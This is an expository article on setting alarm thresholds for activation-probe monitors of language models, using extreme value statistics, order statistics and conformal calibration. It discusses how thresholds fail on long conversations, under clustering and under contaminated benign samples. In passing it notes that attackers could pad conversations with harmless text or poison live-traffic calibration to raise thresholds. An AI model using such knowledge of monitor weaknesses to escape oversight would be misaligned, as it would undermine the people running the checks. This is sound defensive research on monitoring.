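# Extreme value statistics for setting alarm thresholds on language-model activation monitors

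## Why small false-alarm rates on activation monitors are hard to set

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text, turns them into a single score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run language models use these monitors to find dangerous requests and misbehaving AI agents. Almost all of the traffic is harmless, so false alarms need to be very rare, perhaps one in a hundred thousand conversations. Extreme value statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to set the threshold when there are too few harmless data to measure such a low rate directly.

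Activation monitors are in everyday use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, the most common kind, as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that shaped the probes now running on the public versions of Gemini. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), an alarm triggers either an automated safeguard or a human review, so a false alarm applies a safeguard needlessly or wastes a reviewer's time.

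### From activations to an alarm

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. The model uses the activations to work out its next token, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as intermediate computations that the system normally uses and then discards.

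A linear probe is about the simplest thing one can build on top of them. Write h for the list of activations at one token in one chosen layer. The probe has a list of weights w, one for each entry of h, and a single extra number b, the bias. Its score is

s = w·h + b,

which means: multiply each activation by its weight, add up the products, then add b. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts with known labels (harmful and harmless, say), runs them through the model, records the activations, and fits the weights by logistic regression so that the harmful texts get high scores and the harmless ones low scores. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. This works to the extent that the model represents the concept in question along roughly one direction, which for many concepts seems to be the case.

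A conversation has many tokens and therefore many scores. The monitor has to combine them into one number, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

Researchers often pass the score s through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps it to a number between 0 and 1 that resembles a probability. The original s is the score on the logit scale. The sigmoid keeps scores in the same order, so an alarm works equally well on either scale, but it compresses the differences between the highest scores, which makes them harder to study. For example, logits of 9.2 and 11.5 become 0.9999 and 0.99999.

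The last part of the monitor is an alarm threshold t, and the monitor raises an alarm if s is greater than t. Training the probe does not determine t, so it has to be chosen separately, using separate data. The point where the sigmoid gives 0.5 is a poor choice because it reflects the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training data, which is often half and half and very different from real traffic.

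### What a cheap probe can do

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as a user asking a general-purpose chatbot for medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o write a synthetic training set, trained several kinds of probe on the activations of layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the probes on six varied datasets, including medical transcripts, tool-use dialogues and prompts from adversarial testing. Their preferred probe adds a second list of learned weights to the formula above, which determines how much each token counts towards the total.

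This probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion needed by a separate monitor built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. The comparison leaves out the work of computing the activations, which is fair when the monitored model has to compute them anyway to answer the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 377,000 operations per token for a probe that uses every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a small external classifier. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe with only 5,377 parameters recognised harmful requests better than several prompted language models did.

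The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.91 out of 1 on AUROC, the usual summary measure, about as good as medium-sized language models trained or prompted for the same job. But when the team allowed false alarms on 1% of the low-stakes conversations, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and recommended probes as a first filter before a monitor that needs more compute.

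### Why AUROC does not set a threshold

Two rates matter once a threshold t is in place. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign (harmless) units that raise an alarm, and recall is the share of harmful units that do. A unit is whatever the operator counts alarms on, such as a message, a conversation, or a whole agent task. Raising t lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so choosing a threshold means trading fewer false alarms against higher recall.

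AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the trade across all thresholds at once. Plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible t, and AUROC is the area under the resulting curve. Equivalently, it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

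Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful unit and S⁻ is the score of the benign one. The formula does not include the threshold t. Adding 5 to every score would not change the AUROC, but a threshold chosen beforehand would be 5 too low.

AUROC also barely reflects how a monitor performs at the low false-alarm rates that matter here. False-alarm rates below 0.1% occupy one thousandth of the width of the ROC plot, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A monitor could miss every harmful unit at all of those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.999. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar, less clear-cut result from a real test. A probe on an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but with a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, it raised no alarm in any of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe.

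Recall at a stated false-alarm rate is a more useful figure, and developers have begun to report it. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's model Claude assesses its own conversations, it flags 78% of those that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, at a 1% false-alarm rate. This method is not an activation probe, but a probe's recall can be reported the same way. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the amount of traffic.

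### The arithmetic of volume

If a service handles 1,000,000 benign conversations a day, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that to 10 requires a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, or about 10 a day, and that the monitor's recall is 80%. At the 0.1% threshold, it would raise about 8 true alarms and 1,000 false ones each day. A reviewer would have to open more than a hundred conversations, on average, to find a harmful one. If each conversation takes three minutes to read, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 50 hours.

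| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 8 | 44% |

The table holds recall at 80% in every row, which makes the lower rows look better than they should. Raising the threshold usually lowers recall, and for a weak probe it may remove nearly all of it. Even so, when harmful units are this rare, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of units that are harmful before an alarm is good evidence that a unit is harmful.

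Published false-alarm rates for probes are mostly well above that. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments raised an alarm on 0.7% of ordinary short benign prompts, or 7,000 in a million, and on 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They chose its threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

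The alarm rate an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. The system of Cunningham and colleagues guards Claude against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. During a month of testing, its probe passed about 5.5% of production traffic to a second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. On a million conversations, that would be 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. An operator can run a second classifier on 55,000 conversations but can't have people review that many. Very low rates therefore matter most where an alarm goes straight to a person, or interrupts a user or an agent mid-task.

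### Rates below one in n

An operator can set a threshold by scoring a benign sample, meaning a set of harmless units not used to train the probe, and choosing the threshold that the target share of them exceeds. A sample of 10,000 conversations is too small to do this for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, because the expected number of false alarms is only 0.1.

If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance that none of the 10,000 conversations exceeds it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. The chance is 99% for a threshold ten times stricter, and still 37% for one ten times looser, with a true rate of 1 in 10,000. All three thresholds can therefore easily produce no false alarms in the sample, although in service they would produce 10, 1 and 100 a day, respectively. In general, a sample of n benign units can show that the rate is probably not much above 1/n,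 but it gives almost no direct information about rates far below 1/n.

Research samples are often small by this standard. McKenzie and colleagues' test sets are half high-stakes and half low-stakes, and only the low-stakes conversations can raise a false alarm. The smallest set has 86 conversations, 43 of them low-stakes, and 1% of 43 is less than half a conversation. The largest has only about 1,500 low-stakes conversations, enough for a rough estimate of a 1% false-alarm rate but a very poor one of a 0.1% rate. Gao set thresholds in four settings using benign samples of 23 to 372 units.

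A company with a million conversations a day has enough traffic to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes roughly 300,000 benign conversations at the usual 95% confidence. But a day's traffic would also include about 10 harmful conversations, and if the probe works well, their scores are among the highest, which are the ones that determine the threshold. Somebody has to read the top-scoring conversations before the operator can treat the sample as benign. In other settings data is scarce, because long agent tasks are expensive to run and a model that has not yet been released has no public traffic.

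An operator can respond to this shortage in two ways. The first is to place the alarm threshold at one of the highest benign scores observed, which is called an order-statistic threshold. This requires no assumption about the shape of the tail (the thin upper end of the score distribution), but it cannot support false-alarm rates much below 1/n. Gao uses this method and sets no working threshold when the sample is too small for the target rate. The second is to model the tail and extrapolate. The operator chooses a lower level, the fitting threshold u, that a few hundred benign scores exceed, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The operator then sets the alarm threshold at the score where the estimated false-alarm rate equals the target.

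Extrapolation of this kind has a long history outside computing. Hydrologists with a few decades of river records need to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, and insurers need to allow for claims larger than any they have paid. Extreme value statistics gives them a mathematical reason to think such estimates are possible. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a sufficiently high level approximately follow the same two-parameter family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Analysts can therefore use the many moderately high values to estimate how often much higher ones will occur.

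The extrapolation assumes that the unseen part of the tail continues the pattern of the sampled part, which may not hold for a probe. When McKenzie and colleagues tried hand-written prompts, their probe classified a question as high-stakes because it came from someone who had gone out through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The classification changed when they removed the word "emergency". Benign conversations can get high scores for odd, specific reasons like this. If the highest scores in real traffic come from a cause that never occurred in the benign sample, a curve fitted to that sample will not account for them.

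## Choosing the score, the unit and the benign sample

Both ways of setting an alarm threshold start from a list of benign scores, one for each unit. To make the list, the operator must decide what counts as a unit, how to combine its token scores into one number, and which benign units to include. A poor choice in any of these decisions can throw the false-alarm rate off by a factor of ten or more, even if the later fit is good.

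### What counts as one false alarm

The unit should match the harm a false alarm does. If an alarm interrupts a whole session, the unit is the session, because one false alarm anywhere in it is enough to interrupt it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds of Reflection AI's cyber probe per conversation for this reason. If the monitor only blocks individual messages and lets the user carry on, the message is a better unit. If an agent retries failed tasks and a reviewer opens each task once, the unit is the task, including all its retries.

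A false-alarm rate measured on smaller pieces does not determine the rate per unit. Suppose a benign conversation offers n chances of a false alarm, one per message for instance, and each has probability q. If the chances are independent, the probability of no alarm at all is (1 − q)^n, so the conversation's false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

A 5% rate per message becomes 22.6% per conversation with 5 messages, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20.

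Messages in one conversation are rarely independent, though. Gao shows that without knowing how they depend on each other, one can say only that the conversation's rate lies between q and the smaller of nq and 1. The rate is q when every conversation has either n alarms or none, and nq when no conversation has more than one. For q = 5% and n = 10, it could be anything from 5% to 50%. Collecting more messages doesn't narrow this range without information about how the alarms group into conversations.

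Real monitors fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence among the chunks (short segments) of a conversation. At one setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign conversations, and 5.44% of benign conversations. Their figures imply roughly 13 chunks per benign conversation, so if chunks were flagged independently, about 10% of benign conversations would be flagged.

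### From token scores to one score

Pooling, the rule for combining token scores, has a large effect on the upper tail. It is normally done on the logit scale, before any sigmoid.

Taking the mean is the simplest rule. Averaging over many tokens cancels most of the random variation, so long benign conversations get similar scores and the tail is thin. But it also hides attacks that span few tokens. If 50 harmful tokens in a 100,000-token conversation score 10 above the rest, the mean rises by only 0.005.

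The maximum rises by the full 10 wherever those tokens occur. But one odd token in a harmless text has the same effect, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes many false alarms to this effect, where a few high-scoring tokens, such as biological terms in a legitimate expert discussion, can dominate the result.

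As a compromise, a monitor can use a rolling mean, taking the highest average score over any short window of consecutive tokens. With a 16-token window, a single token that scores 16 above its neighbours raises the average by only 1, while a harmful passage longer than the window raises it by the full increase in score. He et al. trained their probe on the average of the eight highest windows, with a penalty for uneven scores in benign texts. Their probe improved recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% over strong baselines. However, the windows overlap, so one extreme token belongs to 16 of them and could still produce all eight of the highest averages.

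An exponential moving average works similarly, but gives older tokens gradually less weight. Each new value is α times the current token's score plus (1 − α) times the previous value, and the monitor again takes the highest value.

Attention pooling uses a weighted average with learned weights:

score = Σ exp(kⱼ)·vⱼ / Σ exp(kⱼ).

Here vⱼ measures how harmful token j appears, and kⱼ measures how much it should count. If one token has nearly all the weight, the result is close to that token's value. In a very long text, hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens with small weights can together outweigh a few important ones, making the result closer to a mean.

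A recurrent probe, such as Reflection AI's, keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token. An early passage can therefore affect much later scores, and high scores may persist for long stretches. The probe still produces one score per token, so the operator has to pool the scores, for instance by taking the maximum.

Kramár and colleagues measured how well such choices work on longer texts. They set each probe's threshold using short prompts, then tested it on harmless coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They also hid attacks in similarly long prompts.

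| Pooling rule | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest attention-weighted 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |

The probes also differ in other ways, so pooling doesn't explain every difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect. Averages over the whole text raise few false alarms but miss most attacks, while a rule based on single-token maxima catches every attack but flags most harmless prompts. Four of the five probes had false-alarm rates around 1% on short prompts, so those rates didn't predict this pattern.

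### The highest token score as a block maximum

If the pooled score is the highest of n token scores, it is a block maximum, the largest value in a block of n observations. Write F(x) for the probability that one benign token scores at most x. If the tokens were independent and had the same distribution, the maximum would be at most x only if all n tokens were, so

P(max ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

Using this directly requires a very accurate F, since a tiny error near 1 grows when raised to the power n. Extreme value theory offers an approximation. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a definite shape as n grows, that shape belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family:

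G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/a]^(−1/ξ)).

The location μ sets roughly where the maxima lie, the scale a > 0 sets how spread out they are, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the upper tail thins out. The formula applies where the square bracket is positive. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which a few maxima lie far above the rest. A negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/a)), which is the Gumbel distribution.

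The GEV distribution helps operators calculate how a threshold should change when conversations get longer. In the Gumbel case, making every block ten times as long moves the distribution of maxima up by a·ln 10, or about 2.3a, so they have to raise the threshold by that amount to keep the same false-alarm rate.

The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution is less useful for fitting conversation scores. A GEV fit uses all of the maxima, including ordinary ones that have no bearing on rare false alarms. The theory also assumes blocks of equal length with similar contents, and conversations vary in both. A generalized Pareto fit to the highest conversation scores makes no assumption about what happens inside each conversation, and its shape parameter ξ has the same meaning as the GEV's.

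### Dependence between neighbouring tokens

High scores come in clusters because tokens in the same passage share a subject and the activations at each token depend on the text before it. A rolling mean adds to the clustering because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens.

The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strong the clustering is. In many cases it is the reciprocal of the average cluster size, as *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) explains, so θ = 0.1 means that high scores come in groups of about ten. Ferreira (2023), in *Clustering of extreme values*, gives the corresponding approximation for the maximum:

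P(max ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ).

A sequence of n clustered tokens behaves like nθ independent ones. This approximation holds for long sequences whose statistical behaviour stays constant and whose widely separated extremes are nearly independent.

If a conversation has 2,000 tokens and θ is 0.1, it behaves like 200 independent tokens. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per conversation, the share of tokens above the threshold has to be about 0.001/200, or 5 in a million. At that rate, a million such conversations, with 2 billion tokens in total, would have 10,000 tokens above the threshold. Those tokens come in clusters of about ten, so about 1,000 conversations, or 0.1%, would have a false alarm.

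An operator who ignored the clustering would divide by 2,000 instead and aim for 5 tokens in 10 million. This would set the threshold higher than necessary, so the monitor would miss more harmful conversations. According to Ferreira, clustering changes the location of the GEV distribution and in general its scale, but not its shape ξ. In the Gumbel case, θ = 0.1 lowers the maxima by about 2.3a, the same effect as having a tenth as many tokens.

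To estimate θ, one can group the high scores into clusters, a procedure called declustering. The runs method, which *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* sets out, works as follows:

1. Choose a high level u and a run length m.
2. Mark every token that scores above u.
3. Put two successive marked tokens in the same cluster if fewer than m tokens lie between them, and in separate clusters otherwise.
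4. Divide the number of clusters by the number of marked tokens. The result is the estimate of θ.

For example, if tokens 40, 41, 43, 300 and 302 score above u and m is 5, there are two clusters and the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4. The same lecture notes apply the method to squared returns on the FTSE 100 share index. With m = 10, the 429 values above u form 134 clusters, so the estimate of θ is about 0.31. An analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest value in each cluster, since those are roughly independent. Fitting all 429 values is also possible, but the usual standard error formulas assume independence, so the standard errors have to come from resampling whole blocks of the series. The intervals method instead estimates θ from the gaps between high values and needs no choice of m.

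Estimates of θ can be badly off. Ferreira simulated an autoregressive series, in which each value depends partly on the previous one, with a true θ of 1. The runs method gave 0.59 on average and the intervals method 0.67. Both estimates were too low because θ describes clustering in the limit of ever higher levels, and a series can cluster at moderate levels but not at extreme ones. (R Documentation's *extremalindex* notes that θ = 1 does not imply independence.) This is a serious problem for a monitor because the alarm threshold may be far above any level at which the operator can estimate θ. In the example above, if θ were 1 at the alarm threshold, the conversation rate would be about 1% instead of 0.1%.

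The scores in a conversation can also be non-stationary, because a typical agent session moves between instructions, user requests, tool output and replies, and each can have its own score distribution. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that it is difficult even to define the extremal index for general non-stationary sequences.

The operator can avoid most of this by fitting one score per conversation, the highest token score. That maximum already reflects any clustering within the conversation, so θ no longer needs estimating. The dataset is much smaller, since ten thousand conversations of 2,000 tokens provide 20 million token scores but only 10,000 conversation scores. Less information is lost than these counts suggest, because ten high-scoring tokens in the same sentence are mostly the same evidence repeated. Modelling token scores makes more sense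 when the operator has only a few dozen very long agent tasks, though the result then depends heavily on θ.

### Conversations of different lengths

When false alarms are rare, the false-alarm rate for a conversation of n tokens is roughly nθ times the per-token rate, so it grows in proportion to length. With the threshold from the example above, it is 0.1% at 2,000 tokens, 1% at 20,000 and nearly 10% at 200,000. Conversation lengths can easily vary this much within one service. In the data of Alfano and colleagues, the median conversation has about 19,000 tokens and the longest about 221,000.

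The simplest solution is to use a benign sample with the same mix of lengths as the traffic and set a single threshold. This gives the right false-alarm rate on average, but long conversations get most of the false alarms. Suppose 90% of conversations have 1,000 tokens and 10% have 50,000. The long ones contain about 85% of all tokens and would get about 85% of the false alarms. Users in these long conversations may also have the most to lose from an interruption.

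An operator who finds that unacceptable could set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but each threshold would then rely on a smaller benign sample, making the estimate of a rare event even less certain. The operator could instead raise the threshold gradually as a conversation gets longer, but that makes harm late in the conversation harder to detect and gives an attacker a reason to fill the conversation with harmless text first. A pooling rule that is less sensitive to length, such as the windowed one in the table, reduces the problem but may not remove it.

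### What the benign sample has to be

The statistical methods treat the benign sample as independent draws from the traffic the monitor will see. Real datasets can violate this assumption in several ways.

Conversations from the same user, or attempts at the same task, tend to resemble each other. If one customer's automated job sends 300 nearly identical prompts about mining explosives, the sample may contain 300 high scores with a single cause. The 6,282 test conversations of Alfano and colleagues belong to only 3,619 groups of related conversations. Keeping one conversation per user would restore independence but also change what the operator is estimating, because heavy users produce more of the real traffic. It's usually better to keep all the conversations and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole users or tasks instead of single conversations.

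The sample must also be separate from the probe's training data. Training lowers the scores of the benign examples it uses, and some training methods act on the highest-scoring token in each example. The upper tail of the training scores is therefore too low, and a threshold based on it would produce too many false alarms. Accidental overlap is common enough to check for. In a published benchmark for predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. To prevent overlap, the operator should assign all rows from the same user, task or request to either training or calibration.

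Finally, the benign sample should come from real traffic. Synthetic conversations are easier to obtain but often less varied. At the stricter of two settings, Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.21% of benign synthetic conversations and 1.32% of benign deployment conversations. A threshold set only on the synthetic conversations would have been too low for deployment.

### Harmful units in the benign sample

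The drawback of real traffic is that some of it is harmful. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 supposedly benign conversations (0.1%) are harmful. They would hardly affect an estimate of the average score. With a good probe, however, all 50 may be among the 1,000 highest scores, which an operator might use to fit the tail.

In the worst case, the 50 harmful examples have the 50 highest scores. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and uses the fifth-highest score as the threshold would then detect only 4 of the 50, a recall of 8%. False alarms would be rarer than intended, so the operator would see nothing wrong in the alarm counts. Fitting a curve to the top 1,000 scores doesn't solve the problem, because the harmful scores make the benign tail look heavier than it is, and extrapolation magnifies the error.

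Labels from an AI judge reduce the contamination but may not eliminate it. Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks that their judge had labelled benign but their probe had flagged, all from conversations with harmful content elsewhere. Many of these chunks appeared to be harmful.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares known-benign data with live traffic for resetting thresholds after a model update. With stored or fresh benign prompts, the average false-alarm rate was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. Estimates from live traffic were either biased or vulnerable to changes in the share of harmful requests and to poisoning, in which an attacker sends high-scoring requests to push the threshold up.

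A reasonable compromise is to draw a fixed sample from real traffic and have people check only the conversations that score above the fitting threshold, because a harmful conversation far below it has almost no effect on the tail. In this example, people would check about 1,000 of the 50,000 conversations, and a strong language model could do a first pass.

The reviewers should judge each conversation by its content, without seeing its score, and use the same definition of harm that will later be used to decide whether an alarm was false. If they remove conversations only because the scores look suspicious, they will also remove some of the benign conversations with extreme scores that the sample needs to include, and the threshold will be too low.

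## Setting a threshold from observed scores alone

With a clean benign sample, an operator can set the alarm threshold by ranking the scores and picking one near the top. For a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a sample of 10,000 conversations, the score that exactly ten of them exceed is too low a threshold slightly more than half the time. Choosing a score a few places higher in the ranking makes this unlikely, and a short calculation shows how many places are needed. A tail model requires extra assumptions, so it is worth using only if it can do something this method can't.

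### Why the obvious choice fails

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed the problem with simulated scores. They generated 1,000 datasets from two overlapping normal distributions. Each dataset had 1,000 scores, about half of them benign. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the benign scores exceeded. Because they knew the distributions, they could calculate each threshold's true false-alarm rate, which was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the estimated rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

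This happens because the sample is random. It may contain fewer high-scoring benign units than expected, which makes the threshold too low. A threshold that is too high is about as likely.

### The true rate at a given rank

Suppose the operator has m independent benign units from the same distribution. Let T be the r-th highest score, and let the monitor raise an alarm on any score above T. The true false-alarm rate q is the probability that a new benign unit scores above T. Since T depends on the sample, q does too.

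To see how much q varies, replace each score by its tail probability, the chance that a new benign unit scores higher. If the scores are continuous, these tail probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores: 1% of units are in the top 1%, 2% are in the top 2%, and so on. The highest score has the smallest tail probability. So q is the r-th smallest of m independent uniform random numbers, which has a known distribution:

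q ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1), with average r/(m + 1).

The chance that q is above the target p follows from a count. It happens when fewer than r of the m units come from the true top p of the benign distribution. The number that do is binomial, so

Pr(q > p) = Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(m−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1.

The operator chooses an acceptable failure probability δ, usually 5%, and takes the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. This choice gives the lowest qualifying threshold and therefore the best recall. If the sum exceeds δ even at r = 1, no rank qualifies and the operator sets no threshold.

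For 10,000 benign conversations and a target of 0.1%, the numbers are as follows.

| Threshold at | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 5th highest | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| 6th highest | 0.06% | 6.7% |
| 10th highest | 0.10% | 46% |
| 11th highest | 0.11% | 58% |

The obvious choice is the 11th highest score, which ten conversations exceed. The safe choice is the fifth highest.

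Tong and colleagues proposed this rule for any classifier that outputs a score. It belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which caps one kind of error and minimizes the other. In their simulation, the rule kept the true rate of the capped error below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets.

Gao applies the same rule to activation probes, again at 95% confidence. With 100 benign units, the threshold is the second-highest score for a 5% target and the fifth-highest for a 10% target. With 372 units, the thresholds are the 12th-highest and 28th-highest scores, respectively. With 23 units, no rank qualifies for either target, so the monitor raises no alarms. Gao does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

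Many researchers don't make this correction. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that reads the activations of models that take both images and text. They set its threshold at the 90th percentile of about 100 safe items and reported it to five decimal places (e.g. 0.25308). With ten of 100 items above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 16%. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score, as Gao did for the same target and sample size, would have kept the true rate below 10% with 95% confidence. This matters little for their main comparison, which uses AUROC, but an operator who copied the procedure could get 50% more false alarms than planned.

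### How many benign units a target needs

The smallest usable sample is one where the highest score just qualifies. With r = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^m, which is the chance that no unit in the sample comes from the true top p. Requiring it to be at most δ gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence and for small p, this is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the sample size needed to use the tenth-highest score.

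| Target false-alarm rate | Units needed to use the highest score | Units needed to use the tenth-highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 310 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 157,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 1,570,000 |

A sample of the minimum size gives a valid threshold, but usually one that is higher than necessary, so the monitor misses harmful units it could have caught. With 2,995 units and a 0.1% target, the average true rate is 0.033%, a third of the target. The threshold also depends on the one conversation with the highest benign score. If that score is far above the second-highest, recall may drop sharply. With 15,700 units and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the average true rate is 0.064%, and no single conversation has much influence.

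Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra units: going from 95% to 99% raises the minimum from 3/p to 4.6/p. This helps an operator with several monitors, since each threshold has its own chance of failing. With ten monitors at 95% confidence, calibrated on separate samples, the chance that at least one exceeds its target could be as high as 40%. Allowing each monitor a 0.5% chance of failure reduces that to below 5% and requires about 5.3/p units per monitor.

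Only the units set aside for calibration count towards these numbers. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee doesn't require a minimum amount of training data, though that amount affects how well the classifier detects the other class. An operator with few benign units therefore has to divide them between training a better probe and certifying a lower false-alarm rate.

### Average guarantees and conformal calibration

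Split conformal calibration, a popular method in machine learning, also ranks the scores but makes a weaker promise. It gives each new unit with score s a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (m + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at most the target p. If the new unit is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration units, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks in the top fraction p is therefore at most p.

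This sets the threshold at the r-th highest score, where r = p(m + 1), rounded down. For 10,000 conversations and a 0.1% target, that is the tenth-highest score. The true false-alarm rate averages just under 0.1% across calibration samples, but the table above gives a 46% chance that the rate for the operator's own sample is above 0.1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) makes the same point and gives the same beta distribution for the false-alarm rate once the calibration set is fixed.

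The average guarantee requires less data than the high-confidence one, 999 units instead of 2,995 for a 0.1% target. With 999 units, though, the true rate has a 37% chance of being above the target and a 5% chance of being about three times the target or more. The right choice depends on how often the operator recalibrates. An operator who sets a new threshold from a fresh sample every week will get roughly the average rate over the year. If one threshold is kept for the life of a model, its error has no chance to average out, so the operator should use the high-confidence guarantee.

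Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured this spread for a phishing filter, which reads email text rather than activations. They repeatedly drew calibration sets from 2,000 legitimate emails and aimed for 1% false alarms. With 100 emails per set, the false-alarm rate on test emails averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails per set, the average was the same but the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 emails.

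Their experiments also show that tied scores can lower recall. When they asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, it returned only ten distinct values. The conformal threshold for a 1% false-alarm target detected 56% of the malicious emails. A threshold tuned on validation data detected 89%, but its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, above the target. Averaging three randomised answers per email produced 105 distinct values and raised the conformal threshold's recall to 73%, with false alarms still within the target. The ranking methods remain valid with ties if the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. But no threshold can separate units with the same score, so the operator may have to accept a much lower false-alarm rate than planned, and lower recall with it.

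A probe's logits rarely tie, but its sigmoid outputs can, because half-precision arithmetic rounds the sigmoid of every logit above about 8.3 to exactly 1. If the chosen benign score is one of these, the threshold is 1, and the monitor can never raise an alarm because no score can exceed it. This is a practical reason to keep scores on the logit scale.

### Alarms on whole conversations and tasks

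Risk control extends both kinds of guarantee to other errors, such as missed detections, as long as the error rate moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that check a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm at the first step whose score crosses the threshold. The paper counts at most one false alarm per safe sequence, so the ranking methods apply to each sequence's most suspicious score.

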